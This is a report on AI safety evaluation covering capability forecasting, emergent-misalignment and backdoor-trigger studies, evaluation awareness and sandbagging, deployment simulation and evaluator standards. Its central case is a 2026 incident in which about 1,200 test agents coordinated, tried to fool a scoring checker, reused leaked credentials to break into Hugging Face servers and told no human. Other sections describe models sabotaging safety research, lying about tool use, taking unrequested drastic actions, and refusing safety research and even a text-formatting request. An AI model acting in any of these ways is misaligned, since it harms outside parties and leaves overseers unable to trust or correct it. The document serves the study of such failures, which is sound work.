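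Scoring the steps therefore gives earlier warning, but the jump can still be harmful. An attacker who needs all 20 steps to take over a network gets nothing from completing 15, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters for harm. Small errors in the predicted success rate per step also compound. If a tester predicts 95 per cent but could be off by up to two percentage points either way, the true chance of completing all 20 steps lies anywhere from 23 to 54 per cent. Agents may also notice their mistakes and try again, which the formula ignores.

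Scoring does not explain every jump in ability. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even with metrics that give partial credit.

### How well the forecasts do now

Researchers still disagree about how predictable task performance is. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in training compute when the amount of training text per parameter is fixed, and extended the law to cases where that ratio varies. But *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie and colleagues, 2025) found little consensus on how to forecast task performance, and warned that performance can fall as well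 as rise with scale. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that Lourie and colleagues showed that only a minority of such scaling laws extrapolate reliably.

Better methods have reduced the forecasting error. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to continue a model's record of accuracy and loss, instead of fitting a curve of a fixed shape. Its forecasts for 66 tasks were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. That is accurate enough for most planning, but for a long task, an error of two points per step produces the wide range calculated above.

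Forecasting a dangerous ability is also harder than most of these exercises. *Signal and Noise* (2025) gives the example of using models of up to 1 billion parameters to predict how a 13-billion-parameter model will perform, on benchmarks where the small models already show some ability. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* notes that nobody had tested earlier methods on hard reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming, which are closer to what worries safety testers.

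Training after the main run adds uncertainty because it often brings out hidden abilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites this as a reason why models trained with similar amounts of computing power differ so widely. A forecast based on compute alone may therefore be wrong about the finished model even if it is right about the raw one.

Testers can rely less on forecasts by testing the large model itself during training, as Shevlane and colleagues recommended. Testers then need to forecast only as far ahead as the next test.

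### Narrow training with broad effects

A model can also acquire new behaviour without getting larger. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing else objectionable. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would wish for.

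The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to eight selected questions about 20 per cent of the time, and sometimes argued that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave such answers to these questions. The rate was about 6 per cent on a broader set that the researchers had fixed in advance, so the 20 per cent figure partly reflects the choice of questions.

Models trained on secure code stayed normal. So did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause the effect, which seems to depend on what the examples imply about the intentions of whoever wrote the code.

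The researchers also trained a version of the model to write flawed code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. About half of this model's answers were misaligned when the trigger was present, compared with fewer than 0.1 per cent when it was absent. Testers who did not know the trigger could have asked hundreds of questions without seeing a misaligned answer.

Later experiments reproduced the effect with other training data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that narrow training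 strengthened an internal pattern associated with morally dubious characters, which then affected answers on unrelated subjects. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the change.

Earlier studies deliberately gave models bad examples. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, came closer to ordinary development. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reward on real tasks where cheating was possible. As it learned to cheat, it also became misaligned in unrelated tests. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Standard safety training made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

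A developer who fine-tunes a model on one subject therefore has to retest it on other subjects, in both conversation and agent tasks. The rates above vary so much with the model, the training data and the questions that no one can use them to predict the effect of a new round of training.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents formed a group that nobody had planned while OpenAI was testing how well individual agents could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, each of which was supposed to work alone, and some ran for days. It switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

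OpenAI published a detailed account in August, as did outside investigators at METR in their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents began messaging each other about tasks that appear to have no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22 per cent) that no model had solved, yet such tasks made up 93 per cent of those the agents later discussed. On the evening of 8 July, an agent working on one of these tasks left a request for help in a shared internal service, where other agents could read it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages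 and files.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to obtain the hidden data without using the flaw. They wrongly concluded from a published paper about the test that a checker would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained that way, and they spent most of their later effort trying to deceive it. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so according to METR the agents could have passed by submitting what they had.

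One agent with a large remaining budget became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found nine that had received work that could be traced to the coordinator. The agents set up personal mailboxes, rules for objecting to each other's plans, and later a way of signing messages to prove who had sent them. Some accepted experiments that would probably ruin their own task, because the results might help the others.

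This work led to the attack on Hugging Face, where agents sought private data that might reveal how the scoring worked. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them for the others. The next morning it found a way to extract data from the company's servers, and after another agent confirmed this, hundreds switched to the attack. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined, and about 700 took part in all. OpenAI reports that they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

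The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found an agent that refused to take part, and another that vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset. It found that only three to six agents considered telling a human what was happening, and none of them told one.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several earlier warning signs and failed to act on them. Agents had left notes for each other during training in May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents using an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

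The number of agents and messages is better established than the agents' motives. METR traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that it had records for the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the activity on the main board. But the records were too long for people to read, so METR's investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The investigators caught it making errors, and could not rule out that it had misled them about the conduct of other agents. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, though it and METR agreed on the questions.

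### What tests of single agents could have shown

Tests of single agents could have revealed some of the contributing factors. An agent with an impossible task will look for ways to cheat whether or not other agents are present, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to end up on the message board. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate of such compromises fell to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level when the model ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI gives customers. That is encouraging for the product, but the harm occurred in a setting without those protections.

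Testing enough agents separately could also have given some idea of what happens when agents share discoveries. Suppose that one agent in a thousand finds a working password. A test of 20 separate agents has a 2 per cent chance of including such an agent, while a group of 1,200 has a 70 per cent chance. If the agents in the group can communicate, they can all use the password once one of them finds it, even though the average agent is no more capable than before.

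Separate runs could not have shown how agents respond to each other, because an agent alone has no coordinator to obey and no peers whose example it can cite. A lone agent also could not have carried out some of the group's experiments. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't use anything it learns about the scoring by submitting. In the group, agents arranged for that information to reach the others. METR concludes that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached several of the group's milestones alone. It adds that the group never found a general way to fool the scoring, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

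OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes the habit spread to unofficial channels, where training sometimes rewarded it. This resembles the emergent misalignment experiments, in which training for one purpose changed behaviour elsewhere. The records of one training run that contributed to the research model contained a warning sign, a sharp rise in the more serious kind of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, so anyone who watched only that rate would have missed the rise.

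### Testing groups of agents

Researchers test groups of models, mostly in simple games. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired agents at random and rewarded them for choosing the same name from a list. The groups settled on shared names without central direction. They also came to favour particular names even when individual agents had shown no preference, so tests of single agents would have missed the bias.

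Other games measure cooperation. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had agents share a resource that runs out if they take too much, such as the fish in a lake. Most models exhausted it, and even the best kept it going in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents decide how much to give to others over several generations. Cooperation varied widely between groups built on different models, and it also varied between runs with the same model. These studies used models that are now about two years old, and none of their games resembles a setting where hundreds of agents have computers and several days to work.

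Results vary because agents react to each other, so a small early difference can grow. In the Hugging Face incident, one message started the main board, and one confirmed discovery redirected hundreds of agents. Results also depend on how instructions are worded. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that agents setting prices for competing firms set them above the competitive level, and that harmless-looking changes in wording substantially altered how far above. Testers also have to choose how many agents to use, what the agents can remember and which agents can contact which others, and may reasonably make different choices.

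A test with many agents can also provide less evidence than its size suggests. If 1,200 agents belong to one group and their behaviour has a correlation of 0.1, the correction described earlier for related prompts shows that they carry about as much information as ten independent agents. Testers would need many separate groups to learn how often groups turn to hacking.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that agents weaken the assumptions behind those practices. Agents that each produce a valid output can still conflict when they work together, and a group's behaviour is hard to trace to any one member. A system may also add agents after it has passed its tests. Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrow claims about a system within stated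 limits, if somebody decides in advance when the evidence expires.

OpenAI now plans to run more tests of how agents interact, and to train agents to be harder to influence through unverified channels. Such tests will be expensive to interpret as well as to run. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits, supplied by OpenAI, to analyse this one group.

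## Whether behaviour under test predicts behaviour after release

Test results help with a release decision only if the model behaves in much the same way after release. Bengio and colleagues give three reasons for the evaluation gap, the difference between a model's results before release and its performance in the world. First, many benchmarks do not accurately measure the intended ability. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a model can often find the right option by a shortcut, which inflates its score. Second, even an accurate benchmark score may poorly predict behaviour with real users. When researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed similar. Third, people use models in so many ways that testers cannot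 anticipate every failure.

These problems would exist even if no model could tell a test from real use. Many models now can, which adds another.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to search the model's answers and written reasoning for remarks about tests. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats this measure as a lower bound, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it. Researchers can also show the model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test, or show it two and ask which one does. This is probably closer to an upper bound, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider the question otherwise.

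People with access to a model's internals can also try to reduce its awareness of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic recorded a model's internal activity on pairs of prompts, one indicating a test and one not, and treated the difference as a signal of evaluation awareness, which it could then weaken.

A model can mention being tested less often than its predecessor yet be better at recognising tests, so counting only its remarks can wrongly suggest that awareness has fallen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes results from AISI, which spent three working days testing whether an early version of the model would sabotage AI safety research. Opus 4.6 mentioned a possible test in 2.3 per cent of interactions, compared with 11.0 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But when AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was the test, Opus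 4.6 chose correctly 80 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for Opus 4.5.

### Why propensity tests suffer most

A test of whether a model would deceive its user is meant to show what the model does when it believes the user is real. If the model recognises that the scenario is a test, the test no longer measures that. This matters less for a mathematics exam, because a model that recognises the exam still has to solve the problems.

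In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used a monitoring model to read GPT-5.2's reasoning. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how its overseers worked in 62 per cent of samples from scheming tests and 76 per cent from cheating tests, but in only 0.12 per cent of real conversations. The monitor also rated how much such reasoning affected the model's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 51 for the scheming tests and 73 for the cheating tests, but below 10 for each of four capability tests. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a scenario about escaping oversight gives a model reason to think about oversight.

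A model might also deliberately do badly on capability tests to avoid extra safeguards, a behaviour called sandbagging that researchers have observed in experiments. Anthropic looked for it in Opus 4.6 by using another model to review 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests, and found no explicit case. It also compared scores on about 200 tasks across saved versions of the model and found eight tasks on which scores dropped markedly. Anthropic could explain six of the drops and thought the other two were probably harmless variation. It acknowledges that these checks could easily miss subtle sandbagging if the model never mentioned it.

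### What outside testers could conclude

In late January 2026, Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for misalignment, received two early versions of Opus 4.6. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments. Those would have taken a long time, so Apollo gave no formal assessment. It stated that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

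The likelihood ratio described earlier supports Apollo's caution. If a misaligned model would recognise the test and behave well, good behaviour in the test is about as likely from a misaligned model as from an aligned one, so it is weak evidence of alignment. AISI did report findings on the same model, but warned that test awareness complicated them. The model mentioned tests much less often in AISI's scenarios than Apollo's account suggests, so test awareness probably depends on the test as well as the model.

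*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) describes AISI's methods and reports results for four earlier models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and had chances to sabotage research meant to change or monitor itself or another model. The researchers used Petri, a testing program in which a second model (the auditor) plays the user and makes up the responses of the tools that the tested model calls. To make the setting more convincing, they copied the tools and working methods of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

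AISI found no confirmed sabotage. An automated judge flagged a small share of the conversations, but human reviewers checked some of these and found only false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3 per cent of cases when it could reason first, and the pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1 per cent. GPT-5 never mentioned this, but that is weak evidence that it did not recognise the tests, because AISI could not see its reasoning.

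Souly and colleagues then tested whether the models had recognised the test from its surroundings or from the task. They took ordinary coding jobs from AISI's use of Claude Code and ran them in the simulated setting. The best of the three Claude models identified the simulated version only 62 per cent of the time, and the other two did worse than guessing. All three still judged the sabotage scenarios to be more test-like than real use, often because the stakes were high.

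The researchers consider suspicion caused by the task less damaging. A model would also be suspicious if a company really gave it such a task, so the test would still resemble real use. This argument is good for a task that a model is given only once, but weaker for a model that does such work every day, because that model would have much more evidence that the work was real.

The models' refusals were not limited to tests. In the tests, Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research they considered inappropriate. In real use, Sonnet 4.5 also refused two of the AISI researchers' own requests, one of which was only to format some text describing the test scenarios. Two cases are too few to establish how common such refusals are. The absence of sabotage is harder to confirm from real use, since a model might wait until it was confident that nobody would catch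 it.

### When awareness changes behaviour

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. In AISI's study, models that mentioned that they might be in a test often carried on with the task and later reasoned as though it were real. Ahlqvist and colleagues report that current models rarely appear to game evaluations. A model may also misbehave when it knows that a situation is real. In the cybersecurity incidents described earlier, Opus 4.7 continued its attack after working out that its target was a real organisation.

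Anthropic tested the effect more directly by weakening four internal signals of evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. Weakening one of them made the model mention tests less and behave somewhat worse in automated audits, mainly by helping more with misuse and following more harmful instructions. Weakening the other three had much smaller effects, as did weakening random signals for comparison. Even after the change, Opus 4.6 misbehaved less often than unaltered Sonnet 4.5.

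Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may help with misuse more readily in real use than the tests suggest. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises a harmful request, in which case it would treat a real criminal's request with the same suspicion. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but it suggests that awareness had a moderate effect on some of the results rather than a large effect on all of them.

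### More realistic audits

Newer models still find audits easy to recognise. In September 2026, Ahlqvist and colleagues, some of them from AISI and Anthropic, showed models an audit transcript beside a real one and asked which was more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would choose the audit half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 chose it 2 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 1 per cent.

To improve the audits, the researchers had the auditor write four drafts of each move. A copy of the tested model criticised each draft, the auditor revised it, and the copy picked the most realistic version. This raised the figures to 7 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 6 per cent for GPT-5.5, so both models still recognised nearly all the audits. The method worked better on Sonnet 4.6, whose figure rose from 10 to 26 per cent.

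The more realistic audits also brought out different misbehaviour. In standard audits, GPT-5.5's bad scores came mostly from drastic actions that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It took these actions when the scenario combined evidence of wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no human it could reach. The realistic audits did not combine these, and GPT-5.5 looked better. Sonnet 4.6 looked worse, because it refused openly harmful requests but went along with harm built into routine work. An unrealistic test can therefore mislead in either direction, even if suspecting a test does not change the model's behaviour, because it presents situations that the model would rarely meet in use.

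Making the audits more realistic led the auditor to stray further from what the testers had told it to examine. When the researchers spent a similar amount on longer, ordinary audits, the worst parts of those audits contained more concerning behaviour but were less realistic.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an earlier model already in use can test a new model on real conversations instead of invented scenarios. In June 2026, OpenAI described a method for this, called Deployment Simulation, in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* and an accompanying paper by Williams and colleagues. Researchers take a random sample of real conversations with the older model, after removing identifying information. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then measures how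 often the replies show several kinds of misbehaviour, and these rates are the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates with the forecast.

When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of the replays as tests, about the same share as for real conversations (5.4 per cent). It correctly classified at least 98.9 per cent of samples from each group of traditional tests, often from obvious clues such as an exam-style question.

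Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. For nine kinds of forbidden content, they compared the simulation with "Challenging Prompts", a set OpenAI uses in its system cards, made up of real users' prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of one kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92 per cent), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54 per cent).

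Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. No model gave an unsafe answer to those prompts, so they predicted no change, but the real rate changed by a factor of 2.5 to 18. Without these three cases, the simulation would have been right in nine of the remaining ten and the difficult prompts in seven. The researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing the outcome only in the four GPT-5.4 cases, and the other nine of the 13 were retrospective tests on earlier releases.

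Another problem with the 92 per cent figure is that nobody knows before release which rates will change by 1.5 times. Over all 27 comparisons, including small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times. But a developer does know how large a change the simulation forecasts. The published figures show that it got the direction right in ten of the 12 cases where it forecast a change of at least 1.5 times. This makes the simulation useful as a warning, though the sample is small.

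### How large the errors were

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The table shows rates per 100,000 replies for five of them, chosen to include both good and bad forecasts.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
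| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for something. The forecast of its rate was too low by a factor of 21, the worst error for GPT-5.4. OpenAI reports that the median error across all the releases was a factor of 1.5.

The simulation did not clearly beat the simplest forecast, which is that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better overall. Of the 11 behaviours whose real rate changed by at least 1.5 times, it was more accurate for eight, compared with three of the other nine. This is reasonable, since the old rate is already a good forecast when little has changed. A developer should therefore use the simulation mainly to look for changes, and not rely on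 its exact rates.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any difference from the real rates had to come from flaws in the replay. These flaws explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI can probably fix much of the replay's inaccuracy, but some uncertainty would remain. Rates often varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI changes its instructions to the model.

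The researchers finalised their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the method and finalised new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they looked at the outcomes. The published forecasts were therefore made without knowledge of the results, but not entirely before release.

Accurate forecasts also do not prove that the grader is accurate. The same grader measures the rates before and after release, so if it misses a kind of deception, both rates will be too low and may still agree. To detect several behaviours, the grader relies on reading the model's reasoning, a method that would stop working if future models reasoned less openly.

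### What the replays miss

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a million replays. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend continuing to run tests that deliberately search for rare but severe failures.

The method can find a new kind of misbehaviour if it is common enough. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of the replays would have found it before release. This was the only new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in the period they studied, so this one case shows little about how many others the search might miss.

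Old conversations also reflect what people asked of an older model. People bring new requests to a more capable model, and those trying to misuse it look for its particular weaknesses. The four models in the study were successive versions of one series, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden jump in capability. The method also replays only one reply, so it leaves out how the conversation would have continued, although early experiments with several replies did not improve the forecasts much.

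Agents that use tools are harder to replay. Their work may involve hundreds of actions that depend on files and websites that have since changed, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could do real damage. The researchers therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used its coding agent. At first, when a model was shown a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time. When the simulator also had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

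Simulated sessions with GPT-5.4 also showed rates of misbehaviour similar to those in its real sessions. This comparison tests how realistic the replay is, but not whether it can predict a new model's behaviour. The paper includes forecasts for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent but does not compare them with its later behaviour. Replaying sessions one at a time would also miss interactions between agents, such as those in the attack on Hugging Face.

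### A version for outside evaluators

Only developers have recent private conversations to replay. Outside evaluators could use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three newer models. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent data. With WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, against 50 per cent for guessing.

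In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. They also ran the grader without the models' reasoning, because outsiders usually cannot see it. The average error for misalignment rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but forecasts of how often models concealed their uncertainty became about three times worse.

The public data was much less useful for agentic behaviour, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. Errors for six such behaviours were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat contains few agentic conversations. About two thirds of the sample had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent were just a single greeting.

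Public conversations allow comparisons between companies' models, even though companies cannot see each other's private data. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Among the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the same model scored better under both methods in 53 of 55 pairs. This is surprising, because Petri tests for serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios, while WildChat is mostly ordinary chat. Both may be measuring a general tendency to behave well. Alternatively, common faults, such as making things up, may dominate both scores, in which case the match is weak evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure which explanation is right.

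They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour other OpenAI models. Replacing the judge with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

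## How mature the evaluation ecosystem is

Outside evaluators lack developers' private conversations, and they also depend on developers for early versions of models, for time to test them and often for free computing power. Shevlane and colleagues called the evaluation ecosystem immature in 2023. A mature one would need at least six things:

- Sound tests, with correct answers and scoring, and tasks hard enough for the strongest models.
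- Common reporting, so that readers can compare results from different evaluators.
- Access to the versions of a model, and the company records, that the question calls for.
- Time to make a serious attempt before the company decides on a release.
- Independence, so that an evaluator loses nothing by reporting bad news.
- Replication, in which a second team repeats a test and gets a similar result.

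Since 2023, evaluators have made much more progress in agreeing on these conditions than in getting companies to meet them.

### Errors in the tests

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark in which a model fixes bugs in real software and passes if its fix gets through automatic tests. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, or 27.6 per cent of the benchmark. At least 59.4 per cent of these had tests that rejected correct fixes. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

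That makes at least 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, on which a model could write a correct repair and still fail. A model that had memorised the official repairs would pass them. Among the top scores, a higher one may therefore have reflected more memorisation rather than more skill. OpenAI is not a neutral judge of benchmarks it competes on, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also rated this one "Flawed" in September. OpenAI has also found errors in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind.

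In June 2026, Epoch AI updated FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics, to address errors in 42 per cent of the problems. If the official answer to a problem is wrong, a model that solves it correctly gets no credit.

These benchmarks measure general ability rather than danger, but they have had many users with a reason to look for faults. Tests of dangerous abilities often have fewer such users because evaluators keep the tasks secret. Marking correct answers wrong is also a worse error in a safety test, because it makes a model look less capable than it is.

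### When models outgrow a test

A test without errors can still be too easy. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate this, METR runs the model on tasks of many lengths, fits a curve that relates success to length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

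Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person 16 hours or longer. If a model succeeds at nearly all the shorter ones, the estimate of its time horizon depends mostly on those five and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length. If the model completed three of the five, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate on tasks of that length would run from about 15 to 95 per cent. METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable, and gave the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview only as "at least 16 hours".

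Cheating makes the estimates still less certain. A model may pass a task without doing it, for instance by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. Counting such runs as failures gives a lower estimate than counting them as successes. For one model, METR's estimate was 11, 71 or more than 270 hours of human work, depending on how it counted cheating. Neither extreme is clearly right, because a model that cheats on a task may or may not have been able to do it without cheating.

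Biology tests have a similar problem. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, compares their scores with those of experts who hold doctorates. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol beat every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests, as earlier OpenAI models had. It scored 68 per cent on the test of the most specialised knowledge, so a better model could still score higher, but the experts' scores no longer help a reader judge what a higher score would mean.

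Evaluators also have to keep their tests out of models' training data. SecureBio keeps some tasks private and compares models' scores on them with their scores on the tasks it shares. A model that does much better on the shared tasks was probably trained on them. SecureBio also puts unusual strings of text in its files, which make leaks easier to trace. The American standards agency NIST started a testing programme in July 2026 that keeps its data out of training and runs every model on the same data with the same measures, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). None of the programme's first three tasks tests a dangerous ability. They are tuning quantum devices, assessing variants in the human genome and recognising events in video for public safety, according to NIST's *AITE Overview*.

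If the questions are secret, though, outsiders cannot check them for errors and have to trust the evaluator to do so.

### What evaluators report

Developers often publish few details of how they reached the results in a system card, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, told NPR that "transparency is quite poor overall right now".

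Government institutes have begun to set out what a good evaluation report should contain. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to explain what they are testing for and what kind of user the test represents, such as a typical user, a specialist or someone with bad intentions. Readers who don't know this may apply the result to the wrong people. The institute favours openness but accepts that evaluators should withhold dangerous data and details of successful attacks on safeguards, according to AISI's summary of its argument.

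The institutes have not settled how much to share or how flexible a report template should be, according to AISI's account of one of their discussions. A rigid template makes reports easier to compare, but it is hard to fit to tests as different as a biology quiz and an attack on a simulated network.

Formal standards have the same difficulty. NIST's outline of a possible international standard for AI testing proposed a general framework without specific instructions because methods were changing so quickly. That was sensible, since a detailed standard might have required benchmarks now known to be faulty, but two evaluators could both follow a general framework and still produce results that nobody can compare. Most existing standards for managing AI risk also predate general-purpose models. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might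 misuse their systems. Without such a list, a reader cannot tell which dangers the tests were meant to cover.

### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have written a more specific standard for their own working conditions. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, is a 19-page document with a checklist on the conditions of an evaluation and on conflicts of interest. SecureBio, which helped to write it, describes how it applies the standard under five headings:

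- Access and resources. SecureBio asks for versions close to the one customers will get, and for versions without safety filters or safety training. If its access was not good enough for some purpose, it states this in its report.
- Conflicts of interest. SecureBio accepts no funding that depends on its results and lets no developer control its work. It discloses whether it took money for the assessment, and any other conflicts.
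- Autonomy. SecureBio chooses the methods and writes the conclusions. The developer sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information.
- Methods and results. SecureBio reports which tests it ran, with which tools and settings, on which versions of the model, and for how long.
- Sensitive information. SecureBio may withhold dangerous biological details, but a developer cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable. The report has to state whether anything withheld affects its conclusions.

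AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) points to early adoption of the forum's standard by Transluce (a research nonprofit that studies and tests AI systems), METR and SecureBio. All three supplied speakers for the standard's launch event, so their adoption is weak evidence of wider appeal.

AEF-1 applies to evaluators, not to the companies they evaluate. If a company offers too little time or access, the evaluator can either decline the work or accept the terms and disclose them.

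### Four days with GPT-6 Astra

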